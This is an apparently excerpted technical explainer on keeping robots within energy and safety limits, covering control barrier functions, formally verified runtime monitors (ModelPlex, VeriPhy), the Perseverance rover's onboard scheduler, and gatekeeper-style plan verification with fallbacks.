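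In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) use "persistification" to mean turning a task into one that robots can continue beyond a single battery charge. To make their energy model an upper bound, they assume that the battery always drains as fast as it would with the motors at full power. They tested the filter on seven small wheeled robots that spread out to monitor a 4.5 by 3.5 m area with wireless chargers along one edge. The measured battery levels stayed within the limits, but the robots covered the area less well whenever some were charging.

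A filter corrects commands based only on the present moment, so a robot could leave the charger after charging only a little and soon have to return. Notomista and Egerstedt added a rule that makes a robot charge fully before it leaves. In simulation, this reduced the total change the filter made to the robot's commands.

*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) uses almost the same $h$ as the drone's, but replaces the straight-line distance to the charger with the length of a planned path. The paper compares this filter with the usual commercial method, in which a robot returns when its battery reaches a fixed percentage. Simulated robots explored mazes 30 m across, with 50 runs for each case.

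At a return speed of 0.1 m/s, robots with the filter covered a median of 204 m², 24% less than the 268 m² covered by robots that turned back at 30%. But the robots with the 30% threshold exceeded their energy budget in most runs, while those with the filter did so far less often. At 0.5 m/s, thresholds of 50% and 60% also prevented violations, but robots with the filter covered 5% more ground than those with the 50% threshold and 20% more than those with the 60% threshold. A fixed percentage doesn't account for the robot's distance from the charger, so the robot turns back earlier than necessary when it is close and risks running out of energy when it is far away.

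The robots with the filter usually arrived with their energy budget almost exactly used up. So did a real rover that explored a set of corridors on a budget of 7 kJ (about 2 Wh), with simulated battery swaps. This is efficient, but the filter won't leave a reserve, so the engineer has to keep any reserve outside the budget.

Fouad and colleagues also examine what happens if the rover uses more power than their model predicts. Up to a point, the rover compensates by returning faster, because its electronics draw power throughout the trip and a quicker trip can use less energy per metre. Beyond that point, no speed uses little enough energy for the rover to get back. Planning a slow return therefore leaves room for error. The example drone has no such room, because its assumed 15 Wh per kilometre is its consumption at top speed, which is already its most efficient speed.

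In an unexplored building, the planned path to the charger can also change suddenly. If a new path is longer, $h$ drops at once, and the filter cannot act gradually. In Fouad and colleagues' method, the robot accepts a new path only if it still meets the energy conditions on that path. Otherwise it keeps its old path and extends it as it moves. The guarantee assumes that obstacles stay where they are, so it no longer applies if somebody shuts a door on the old path.

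*Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control* (Niu, Nasif and Notomista, 2026) combines energy limits with danger zones. It estimates the energy needed to reach the charger along a path that avoids these zones. Because the measurements are noisy, the filter represents each robot's position as a probability distribution and limits the probability that the robot is inside a danger zone.

The filter ran on four real robots with simulated battery levels. As one robot's battery ran low, the filter steered two others out of its way, which disrupted the task somewhat, and the low robot reached the charger in time. Finding the paths took nearly all of each 0.066-second control cycle. In 100 simulations with ten robots, no robot entered a danger zone or fell below the 10% energy limit. If the simulator is accurate, the formula for clean simulation runs puts the failure rate below about 3%.

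In *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs*, Niu and Notomista (2026) extend the method to drones that drop water on wildfires, where the hottest areas are the danger zones. They report simulations and tests with real quadcopters over several charging cycles.

*Multi-robot energy autonomy with wind and constrained resources* (Fouad and Beltrame, 2021) describes the closest published match to the drone at the mast, a filter that accounts for wind and was tested in simulation. The filter assumes that the wind is known and that control commands have no limit. Neither assumption would have held in the 2020 police drone accident, when the wind exceeded both the forecast and the drone's top speed.

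### When the filter has no good command to choose

A formula for $h$ counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state it covers, some command that the robot can actually carry out meets the condition. This is often the hardest part of the design. If $h$ is the distance to the wall, the margin is positive even for the car that no controller could save, one metre from the wall at 100 km/h. With brakes that slow it by 8 m/s², it needs about 48 m to stop. A better formula subtracts the stopping distance:

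$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking rate. The car's margin is then about −47 m.

In general, $h$ should be positive only in recoverable states. Ames and colleagues show that if some controller can keep the robot inside a closed and bounded safe set, then under mild conditions $h$ is a valid barrier function on that set. The remaining problem is finding such a set, which can be quite difficult for a complicated robot.

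Wabersich and colleagues start from a set that engineers already know how to calculate and turn it directly into a barrier function, provided the set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Another approach is to use a backup manoeuvre. The quadrotor filter in *FastBridge* (2026) predicts where this manoeuvre would take the aircraft and requires the predicted path to avoid obstacles and end in a safe hover. The filter can then fall back on the manoeuvre's own command.

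The eware method, described in *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025), repeatedly constructs a flight that continues the mission for a while and then returns to the charger, and checks that the robot has enough energy to complete it. This is simpler to apply than a method that uses a barrier function, but it does not correct commands gradually.

Two conditions can conflict even if each is achievable alone. Suppose a wall stands between the drone and its base, and $h$ uses the straight-line distance home. When the energy margin reaches zero, the energy condition requires the drone to fly towards the wall at full speed, while the obstacle condition requires it to slow down. Measuring the distance along a safe path around the wall corrects both the energy estimate and the direction of travel.

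Niu and colleagues' path planner assumes, when planning for one robot, that the others can stand still. They point out that if several robots near a danger zone need to charge at the same time, paths that are safe individually may together break the team's safety limit. The wildfire version plans for the worst that neighbouring robots might do, which makes it more cautious.

Ranking the conditions can also resolve a conflict between them. Fouad and Beltrame's robots share one charger and adjust their minimum battery levels so that they arrive at different times. A robot may need to lower its minimum to avoid arriving at the same time as another, but the minimum must not drop low enough to damage the battery, and this limit takes priority. Ranking didn't resolve the conflict between the two drones at the fence because both rules protected against serious harm. Here, breaking the lower-ranked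 rule may only cause a queue at the charger.

Limits on motors and control surfaces can also rule out every command that the safety conditions allow. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that certify a whole region of states in which the filter always has a command that satisfies both. The tests apply only to systems with linear equations, such as simplified models of an aircraft.

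A filter can also make a robot stall. Suppose the robot's goal is directly behind a long wall and its controller always steers straight at the goal. The filter removes the movement towards the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stops there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted stopping points, and cases where a filtered robot circles endlessly or moves ever farther away.

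A stalled robot, like a deadlocked one, can satisfy every safety rule and never finish its task. The filter can't find a way around the wall because it only computes the safe command closest to the one it receives, so the planner has to supply a different route. Until it does, the robot keeps using energy, and an energy filter will eventually send it back to its charger.

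## Proving a model safe and monitoring whether reality fits it

The energy filter protects the drone's reserve only if the flight home uses no more than 15 Wh per kilometre, but the filter does not check this. A claim about the physical world that a proof depends on, like this one, is a *model assumption*. André Platzer, Stefan Mitsch and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a two-step method for handling such assumptions. Engineers first prove that a model of the robot is safe, then give the real robot a monitor that checks whether its behaviour still fits the model.

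Proof has a clear advantage over testing and simulation, which cover only the cases engineers try. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that a test uses one top speed, such as 2 m/s, while a proof can treat the top speed as a symbol and cover every value. But a proof, like a simulation, can't show that its model is realistic. In the formula for clean simulation runs, $3/N + d$, a proof that the model never fails removes the $3/N$ and leaves $d$, the error in the model.

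Nobody can prove that a model fits the world in general, so *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks only whether the model fits the current execution so far. While it does, the safety proof applies to the real robot.

### Writing the robot and its physics as one program

The proofs use *hybrid programs*, which combine ordinary program steps with differential equations, the equations that describe how quantities change over time.

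| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x := 3$ | Set $x$ to 3 |
| $x := *$ | Set $x$ to any number at all |
| $?Q$ | Continue only if $Q$ is true |
| $a;\, b$ | Do $a$, then $b$ |
| $a \cup b$ | Do either $a$ or $b$ |
| $a^*$ | Repeat $a$ any number of times |
| $x' = c \;\&\; Q$ | Let $x$ change at rate $c$ for any length of time while $Q$ stays true |

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use the example of a robot driving along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance $d$. Its controller runs at least once every $T$ seconds, and its top speed is $V$. In one control period the robot can't travel further than $TV$, so the controller may choose any speed up to $V$ if $d \ge TV$. Otherwise it must stop:

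$$\text{ctrl} \equiv \bigl((?\,d \ge TV;\; v := *;\; ?\,0 \le v \le V) \,\cup\, v := 0\bigr);\; t := 0$$

$$\text{plant} \equiv \{d' = -v,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le T\}$$

Engineers call the physical part of the system the *plant*. Here, the plant reduces the distance at the chosen speed until the controller runs again, at most $T$ seconds later. The model assumes that the robot can change speed instantly.

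The program allows the controller to pick any speed that passes the tests, so a proof about the program covers every controller that picks only such speeds.

*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is a language for stating and proving facts about hybrid programs. The formula $[a]P$ means that $P$ is true after every possible run of $a$, and $\langle a \rangle P$ means that it is true after at least one. The safety claim for the corridor robot is

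$$d \ge 0 \land V \ge 0 \land T \ge 0 \;\rightarrow\; [(\text{ctrl};\, \text{plant})^*]\; d \ge 0$$

In words, a robot that hasn't hit the obstacle when it starts will never hit it, however many cycles it runs. Engineers prove such claims in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs. It checks each step of the proof, and people supply the ideas it can't find automatically.

### A fuel rule and its proof

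The same rule works for fuel. The following version is an illustration, not a published model. Let $f$ be the fuel in the tank, $r$ the rate at which the robot burns it, $R$ the highest possible burn rate and $m$ the reserve. The robot may run its engine for another control period only if

$$f \ge RT + m$$

With a maximum burn rate of 0.2 kg/s, a period of 0.5 s and a reserve of 5 kg, the controller can run the engine only if at least $0.2 \times 0.5 + 5 = 5.1$ kg of fuel remains. Otherwise, it must switch the engine off, so that $r = 0$.

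The proof that the fuel never falls below $m$ rests on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is simply $f \ge m$. If the engine is off during a cycle, the fuel stays the same and the invariant survives. If the engine is on, a sharper condition describes what happens within the cycle:

$$f \ge m + r\,(T - t)$$

The right-hand side is the reserve plus the fuel the robot could still burn before the next check. When the cycle begins, $t = 0$ and the condition is true, because the controller has just checked that $f \ge RT + m$ and $r$ is at most $R$. From then on, both sides fall at the same rate $r$, so the condition stays true. Because $t$ never exceeds $T$, the right-hand side never drops below $m$. The invariant therefore holds throughout the cycle, and by induction after any number of cycles, for every choice of $R$, $T$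 and $m$.

This short proof assumes that the engine never burns more than 0.2 kg/s, the controller runs every half second, and the gauge is right. The rule covers only the next half second, and the model assumes that switching the engine off is safe and stops all fuel use. A ground vehicle can safely switch its engine off, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its reserve would have to include the fuel for flying home and landing.

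Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. Mitsch and Platzer do this by adding sensor error to their model of a similar example, a water tank that must not overflow. If the fuel gauge can be wrong by up to 0.2 kg, the robot needs a reading of at least 5.3 kg. The gauge's error raises this threshold by twice as much as the fuel burned in a cycle does.

### How ModelPlex turns a proof into monitors

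ModelPlex is the part of KeYmaera X that derives monitors from a model. On the real robot, sensors supply the values before a step, $x$, and after it, $x^+$. The monitor has to decide whether the model could have produced that change, which in dL is the formula

$$\langle \text{ctrl};\, \text{plant} \rangle\,(x = x^+)$$

A robot can't easily evaluate this formula directly, because it would have to try out all the program's choices and solve its differential equations. ModelPlex has the theorem prover work on the formula before anyone knows the numbers. The prover can't complete the proof, since not every pair of values fits the model, but it can simplify the formula until only ordinary comparisons between numbers remain. Those comparisons become the monitor. Each time they are true at run time, they complete the proof for that step.

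Evaluating the finished formula takes time proportional to its length, so the robot can do it in every cycle. Deriving the formula automatically also avoids mistakes that people easily make. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of $t := 0$ in the water tank model. An engineer might wrongly read this as requiring the clock to show zero at the end of the cycle, although time has passed since the reset.

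For the fuel example, the *controller monitor* would be the following, leaving out the requirements that $R$ and $T$ not be negative:

$$\bigl((f \ge RT + m \,\land\, 0 \le r^+ \le R) \,\lor\, r^+ = 0\bigr) \,\land\, t^+ = 0 \,\land\, f^+ = f$$

The check accepts a burn rate in the permitted range if there is enough fuel, and it always accepts switching the engine off. A final condition prevents the controller from changing the recorded fuel level. If the check fails, the robot ignores the command and switches the engine off, which the proof showed to be safe in the model.

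The *plant monitor* checks the physics. An exact version would require $f^+ = f - r\,t^+$, but real measurements never match an equation perfectly. Bohrer and colleagues use a looser check taken from the safety proof. For fuel, it would be

$$0 \le t^+ \le T \;\land\; f^+ \ge m + r\,(T - t^+)$$

This check also covers timing. If a control cycle takes 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s, the check fails. Late-running software caused all 34 of SOTER's simulated crashes. A plant monitor would report such a delay, but only after it had happened.

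The looser check causes fewer false alarms, but it can also react much later. Suppose the tank holds 20 kg and a leak raises fuel loss from 0.2 to 0.3 kg/s. After half a second, the exact equation predicts 19.9 kg but the tank holds 19.85, so an exact check with a perfect gauge would fail at once. The looser check requires only 5 kg at the end of a full cycle, so it keeps passing for about 50 seconds. If a cycle then starts with exactly 5.1 kg, it ends with 4.95, and the monitor reports a problem only after the robot has broken the reserve rule. An engineer who wanted an earlier warning could compare readings 20 seconds apart, when the fuel would have dropped 2 kg more than predicted, enough for even a poor gauge to show.

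Mitsch and Platzer address late detection with a *prediction monitor*. Before the robot carries out a command, this monitor checks whether the next state could be unsafe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. Allowing for an extra loss of 0.1 kg/s raises the threshold to 5.15 kg, and the cycle with the leak then ends with the 5 kg reserve intact. But if the leak continues with the engine off, the robot can't protect its reserve.

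*ModelPlex* monitors resemble the switching logic in Simplex. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs in deriving its monitors from a verified model, proving them correct, and checking the physics as well as the controller.

### Carrying the proof down to machine code

A correct formula can still become a faulty program. A programmer may copy it wrongly, the computer may round a number the wrong way, or the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, may contain a bug. VeriPhy is a chain of tools that rules out these errors with further proofs.

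VeriPhy first puts the monitors into a loop around the untrusted controller. In each cycle, the controller proposes a command, the controller monitor accepts it or substitutes the fallback, the robot acts, the sensors take new readings, and the plant monitor compares them with the model.

The next step deals with rounding. The proof uses real numbers with unlimited precision, whereas the robot's computer uses 32-bit whole numbers. VeriPhy represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound that are certain to enclose the true value, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if the fuel is between 5,099 and 5,101 grams, it is unknown whether there are at least 5,100. VeriPhy treats "unknown" as a failure, so the robot would switch its engine off.

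Finally, VeriPhy writes the loop in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the original program. A separate, verified checker also rechecks the KeYmaera X proof, taking 6.5 seconds for the corridor robot. The guarantee therefore covers the program that the processor runs. If the sensor readings are accurate and the program reports no violation of the physical model, the robot is in a safe state. The chain still relies on a few unverified parts, such as the software that solves its arithmetic problems.

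Bohrer and colleagues tried this on a real robot, a GoPiGo3 with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 cm/s. With up to 220 milliseconds between checks, the rule required at least 5.5 cm of free distance. One of the two controllers was deliberately faulty and accelerated to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm away, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm left. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. The trials show that the verified program runs fast enough on cheap hardware and doesn't stop the robot needlessly often, but a robot this slow can stop almost instantly, as the model assumes.

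### What is lost when the plant monitor fails

When the controller monitor rejects a command, the safety guarantee still holds because the robot switches to a fallback that the proof covers. But when the plant monitor detects that the robot's behavior doesn't match the model, the proof no longer shows that the fallback will work. For instance, a robot braking on ice may not stop within the distance that the model predicts.

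When this happens, VeriPhy's verified program exits its control loop and runs user-supplied recovery code. The recovery is only best-effort. Mitsch and Platzer show that engineers can still guarantee safety if they know a limit on how far the real physics departs from the model. Without such a limit, no monitor can guarantee safety, because anything could happen between two sensor readings.

### A car on three simulated tracks

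The corridor robot drives in a straight line and changes speed instantly. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes. A planner gives it waypoints joined by straight lines and arcs, with a range of permitted speeds at each waypoint. No real vehicle follows an arc perfectly, so the model allows for a band around the path, and the engineer sets its size by choosing a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

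The vehicle may exceed a waypoint's upper speed limit $v_h$ on the way there, provided that it can slow down in time. If it is driving straight at speed $v$ with acceleration $a$, and can brake at rate $B$, the controller monitor requires

$$vT + \frac{a}{2}T^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2 - v_h^2}{2B} + \varepsilon \;\le\; \text{distance to the waypoint}$$

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers before the next check, and the fraction is the distance it then needs to slow down. For example, suppose a car is travelling at a steady 10 m/s towards a waypoint with a speed limit of 5 m/s. If it checks every 0.1 s, brakes at 5 m/s² and has a tolerance of 1 m, it needs $1 + 7.5 + 1 = 9.5$ m. If the waypoint is closer than that, the monitor rejects the command to hold 10 m/s.

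The study proves two theorems about this model. The safety theorem states that the vehicle's speed is in the permitted range whenever the vehicle is within $\varepsilon$ of its waypoint. The invariant used in the proof also implies that the vehicle stays inside the band.

The liveness theorem states that however long the vehicle has been driving, it can still reach its waypoint at a permitted speed if it is moving forward and hasn't passed the waypoint. The safety rules therefore can't trap the vehicle the way the map rule trapped the rover Dala. But the theorem shows only that some sequence of permitted accelerations leads to the waypoint, and an untrusted controller might never choose such a sequence.

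Neither theorem covers obstacles. If the planner puts a waypoint inside a wall, the vehicle can hit the wall while meeting every condition of the proof. Bohrer and colleagues left obstacles out so that engineers could check the plan for collisions separately. They also assume perfect sensing.

People had to intervene 279 times in the safety proof and 589 times in the liveness proof, mostly to simplify expressions so that the software could continue. The software carried out about 54,000 steps for safety and 226,000 for liveness. Rechecking both proofs takes less than two minutes. Engineers can reuse them for another vehicle by changing the values for braking, delay and tolerance, as long as the same equations describe its motion.

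The researchers then tested the monitors on a simulated car in AirSim, an existing simulator with more detailed physics than their model, so they did not test the safety method in the same model it relies on. Three controllers steered in proportion to the car's deviation from its path and were tuned for different speeds. A cruder one switched between hard left and hard right, and amateur human drivers provided a comparison. The tolerance was 1 m. The table shows how often the plant monitor failed.

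| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Large clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, slowest | 8.2% | 4.0% | 66% |
| Proportional, middle | 8.5% | 6.8% | 66% |
| Proportional, fastest | 14% | 11% | 66% |
| Hard left or hard right | 36.8% | 18.6% | Did not finish |
| Human | 41.3% | 21.1% | 48% |

The controller monitor failed much less often, between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time. So the commands nearly always followed the rules, and most of the failures came from differences between the simulated physics and the model. The car never violated the safety condition.

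### How much the guarantee is worth

Bohrer and colleagues' conclusion that the formal guarantees apply most of the time is true for the proportional controllers on the rectangle and in the tight turns. On the clover, the plant monitor failed in about two-thirds of checks, so the proof covered at most a third of the drive. The lack of safety violations during the rest is an encouraging but ordinary test result. The theorem doesn't explain it and gives no reason to expect the same on another track.

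Failures were also more common at high speed, so the guarantee was weakest when a crash would do the most harm. The car averaged 29.5 m/s (about 106 km/h) on the clover, and on the other two tracks the fastest proportional controller failed more often than the slowest. An average failure rate over all three tracks would not show this pattern.

A check can fail when the car is in no danger, for example when it drifts slightly outside a 1 m band with nothing nearby to hit. On a busy road, frequent braking in response to such false alarms could itself cause accidents.

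Engineers can reduce the failures by choosing a larger tolerance, since the theorem holds for any value. But a car with a tolerance of 3 m could be in the next lane and still satisfy the theorem. They can instead use a more accurate model, but this usually makes the proof harder. Mitsch and Platzer regard frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising.

Adding the monitor is still an improvement on a proof alone. During tests, it can reveal modelling errors, such as the wheel slip that Jäger and colleagues left out, often before those errors cause harm. Engineers can also use its record to see where the model fits badly, and on the clover this information was probably more useful than the guarantee.

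### Checking one assumption at a time

A monitor can also watch a single assumption instead of a whole physical model. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, did this for a simulated delivery robot. They used the model checker UPPAAL to verify that the robot would never hit anything while moving. The proof assumed that obstacles move no faster than 0.2 m/s.

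The robot brakes when an obstacle comes closer than

$$d_{\text{collision}} = d_{\text{brake}} + v_{\max}\, t_{\text{brake}} + b$$

where $d_{\text{brake}}$ is its own braking distance, $t_{\text{brake}}$ its braking time, $v_{\max}$ the assumed top speed of the obstacle, and $b$ a buffer found by experiment. If braking takes 2 seconds, the robot allows 0.4 m for the obstacle's movement. An obstacle moving at 0.25 m/s covers 0.5 m in that time, so the robot may stop too late.

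The monitor therefore measured the speeds of obstacles within a certain radius and made the robot brake as soon as one exceeded 0.2 m/s. With a suitable radius, the robot avoided collisions in some conditions that the proof didn't cover. It still collided when the radius was too small or the obstacles were much too fast.

The right radius depends on how fast an obstacle might be moving when it breaks the assumption, so the engineer still has to assume a maximum speed, only a higher one. Mitsch and Platzer's method likewise requires a known limit on deviations. In both methods, the monitor helps only if it detects the problem while the robot can still stay safe. The drone at the mast must therefore estimate the energy needed for the return flight from the wind on the way out, because it can measure that consumption directly only after turning for home.

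The delivery robot's protection has another weakness because the researchers translated their verified model into Python by hand. A mistake in the translation could have invalidated the proof without triggering the monitor. VeriPhy's chain of proofs rules out this kind of mistake.

What a proof guarantees also depends on how it defines safety. The delivery robot met its requirement if it was stationary when a collision happened, even if it had stopped in someone's path. Mitsch and colleagues proved a stronger property, that their ground robots also leave moving obstacles enough room to stop.

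### Later work

Researchers have since combined assumption monitors with other kinds of proof. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes a simulated Mars rover with several verified parts. For one part, the researchers used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools, to verify how the rover's decision-making software interacts with its environment. They used ROSMonitoring to check at run time whether the Dafny model's assumptions were true.

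*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the early ModelPlex monitors to systems whose sensors don't reveal the complete state. According to Bohrer's project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work replaced VeriPhy's foundations with constructive hybrid games to make verified execution more robust and to support more kinds of model.

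In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the untrusted controller is a neural network that drives a car on a highway. ModelPlex can monitor it without access to its internal workings, because the monitor needs only the values before and after each decision. The paper illustrates this with a simpler car that must keep its position $p$ above zero. Its monitor requires

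$$p^+ = p \,\land\, p + T v^+ > 0 \,\land\, t^+ = 0$$

This rule is less cautious than the corridor robot's because it uses the chosen velocity $v^+$ instead of the top speed. The car may therefore continue slowly near the limit, where the corridor robot has to stop. The same change would help in the fuel example. A robot with 5.05 kg left couldn't run its engine under the original rule, but under the new one it could burn 0.1 kg/s for half a second and finish with exactly 5 kg.

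*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the combination to a component of Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars. Like the corridor robot's model, the paper's models specify only which commands the controller may send. In one example, the controller may choose zero or any negative value.

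## Planning again with live data

A command gate, an override or a safety filter can keep the drone within its energy limit, but searching for another way to inspect the mast requires a planner that has the current wind and battery level. At the mast the drone has 46 Wh but needs 48 to do the whole job, because the flight home uses 15 Wh per kilometre. Wind is usually weaker near the ground, so flying home lower may use only 13 Wh per kilometre. The drone would then need 44 Wh and could do the whole job. A planner could also shorten the inspection or pick a closer landing site.

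The drone's original planner had the energy rule but the wrong figure for the wind. Planning again with the right figure corrects the plan itself, whereas a guard leaves the bad plan in place and blocks it one step at a time. However, planning is slow, and a planner running on the robot can make mistakes that nobody is there to catch.

### Repairing part of a plan

LAAS's work on the first difficulty led to IxTeT-eXeC, which Solange Lemai and Félix Ingrand described in *Interleaving Temporal Planning and Execution in Robotics Domains* (2004). Its plans gave each action a range of possible start times, so a short delay only narrowed the ranges. The robot also reported its actual resource levels. If a report contradicted the plan, for instance because a drive had used too much energy, the system removed the affected part and searched for a replacement while the robot carried on with the rest.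 If it couldn't find one, it planned again from scratch.

Repairing a plan is often quicker than making a new one because most of the old plan can be kept. But the robot acts on an incomplete plan during the repair, which is acceptable only if the actions under way don't depend on the missing part.

### Scheduling against the battery on Mars

The Perseverance rover has scheduled its own activities since October 2023. Before that, as Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust*, operators sent a fixed timetable for waking, heating, working and sleeping. They added generous margins because they couldn't predict how long an activity would take or how cold the motors would be. On the older Curiosity rover, activities took 28% less time than allotted on average.

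Operators now send a list of activities, each with a priority, a range of permitted start times and conditions such as "only after the drive has finished". The rover schedules them and its own sleep periods, but the waypoints for the AI-planned drives of December 2025 came from Earth.

Energy limits nearly every choice, because the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes how the scheduler projects the battery's estimated charge forward as a timeline that changes with each activity, heating period and sleep. The scheduler then takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it rules out any permitted start times that would take the charge below a minimum, exceed the peak power limit or break another condition. If any times are left, it picks one. Operators can also require a certain charge at the end of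 the plan, for the next plan to start with.

In an invented example, the battery is at 70%, the minimum is 40%, and a drive is expected to use 25 percentage points. An extra set of pictures would use 8 more and leave the battery at 37%, so the scheduler omits it. If the drive then uses only 20 points, the battery is at 50% and the scheduler can add the pictures, which a fixed timetable couldn't have included.

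The scheduler never moves an activity it has already placed. If it puts a drive at ten o'clock, a lower-priority observation that can happen only at ten is lost, even if the drive could have waited until noon. JPL accepted this to save computing time. The rover's processor runs at 133 MHz, far slower than a phone's, and about 90 software tasks share it.

Making a schedule can take tens of seconds, but activities have to start within a couple of seconds of their planned times. A separate program therefore carries out the schedule, checking it about once a second. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay it if the motors are still too cold. If the delay grows too long, the program cancels the activity's slot and triggers rescheduling. Failed activities, large timing errors, the rover waking up and a timer also trigger rescheduling. While the scheduler works, it doesn't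 change the next few activities, so that it doesn't plan for a time that has already passed.

### What the rover's record shows

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run for more than 700 sols and was revising its schedule an average of 16 times a day. In the first year, a scheduling cycle took 6 seconds on average. Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in that time, including 75 metres on a single drive.

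The extra distance comes from using the real battery level. Waldram (2025) explains in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that operators can't plan a self-steered drive that takes the predicted charge below 40%. The rover usually has more charge than they predicted, so a drive can last longer. The drive commands can still stop the rover if the charge falls too low, which is an ordinary live check underneath the planner.

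Saved energy helps only if the rover can use it. In the planner's first months, the rover had to discard 20% of the savings because of limits on the battery's charge. JPL therefore added optional activities, which run only if there is energy and time to spare. Chien's earlier talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025), reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96% of these activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's planned activities.

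Testing before the launch of the planner's first version found 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones were in how it managed heating. In the first year on Mars, JPL filed five anomaly reports about flaws in the planner's software, and in two cases the rover lost an activity. None of these faults forced JPL to go back to fixed timetables. Applying the formula for clean runs to the 656 sols up to September 2025 would put the chance of a fault that serious below about 0.5% per sol, if the sols were independent.

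That figure applies to the planner and the protections beneath it together. The planner can operate the instruments only by starting command sequences that operators have prepared, and it can't change the times set aside for communication. The fault monitors that protect against human mistakes also protect against the planner's, and extra monitors cover battery charge and planning errors. JPL moved the energy constraint into the planner and kept these protections.

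### Verifying a new plan before adopting it

A robot among moving obstacles may have only a fraction of a second to decide whether a new plan is safe. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) present *gatekeeper*, a method that checks each new plan from the planner together with a fallback. It builds several candidates, each of which follows the new plan until a switching time $T_S$ and then changes to the fallback. It simulates them all, discards the unsafe ones and commits the robot to the remaining candidate with the latest $T_S$.

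For example, when the drone is at the mast, its planner proposes the full two-minute inspection, which uses 4 Wh a minute. The fallback is to fly home.

| Inspects for | Charge on leaving (Wh) | Lands with (Wh) | Keeps the 10 Wh reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 46 | 16 | Yes |
| 30 s | 44 | 14 | Yes |
| 60 s | 42 | 12 | Yes |
| 90 s | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| 120 s | 38 | 8 | No |

The drone commits to 90 seconds of inspection followed by the flight home. If three-quarters of an inspection is useless, the command gate's refusal is better. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) lets engineers rank the safe candidates by any criterion, so they could rank leaving at once above a partial inspection.

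*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extends the method to limited resources such as energy. A candidate is valid if it stays within the region known to be safe, never exceeds the resource budget, and ends somewhere the robot can renew the resource and remain safe indefinitely. For the drone, that place is its base. If no candidate is valid, the robot keeps following the last plan it committed to.

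The proof that this keeps the robot safe is by induction. Let $p_k$ be the plan the robot commits to at update $k$. The claim is that every $p_k$ is safe from update $k$ onward.

- **Start.** The robot doesn't set off until it has a valid plan $p_0$, which is safe until it reaches the base and safe there afterwards.
- **Next update.** Assume $p_k$ is safe. If the method finds a valid candidate, that becomes $p_{k+1}$, and it is safe because it passed the check. If not, $p_{k+1}$ is the rest of $p_k$, which is safe by assumption.

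So the robot always has a safe plan, including a way to finish it. As with Simplex, nobody has to verify the planner, which may even be a language model, because a bad proposal can at worst make the robot return home early. A slow planner does no harm either, because the robot keeps following its last verified plan. This answers the objection about computing time well, but the software that steers the robot along the plan must still run on time.

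The proof requires an old plan to stay safe when new information arrives. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the known safe region only grows and that the rate of resource use is known. Wind can break the second assumption. Suppose the wind strengthens after 60 seconds of inspection, so that the flight home takes 16.5 Wh per kilometre. The drone has 42 Wh and needs 43, so no candidate is valid. Under the rule, it keeps to its old plan, inspects for another 30 seconds and lands with 7 Wh, instead of the 9 Wh it would have had if it had left immediately.

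An engineer can avoid this by checking every candidate against the strongest wind that could arise before landing. The original method allows for disturbances up to a known limit. The drone would then turn back earlier on calm days. Simplex has the same drawback because it also assumes the worst.

### What other road users could do

For a car, the main uncertainty is what other road users will do. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich addressed this in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). Their method calculates a reachable set for each road user, which contains everywhere they could be at each moment while obeying the traffic rules. The car may adopt a new trajectory only if both the trajectory and a fallback that starts where it ends, such as braking to a stop, avoid all these sets. Otherwise,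 the car carries out the last fallback it verified.

The fallback makes such a cautious prediction usable. A pedestrian who moves at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 6 m after three seconds and within 20 m after ten. Over a whole journey, the sets of possible positions would cover every road, and no plan could pass verification. But the car needs to verify only a short stretch and a safe stop, and can then repeat the calculation with new measurements.

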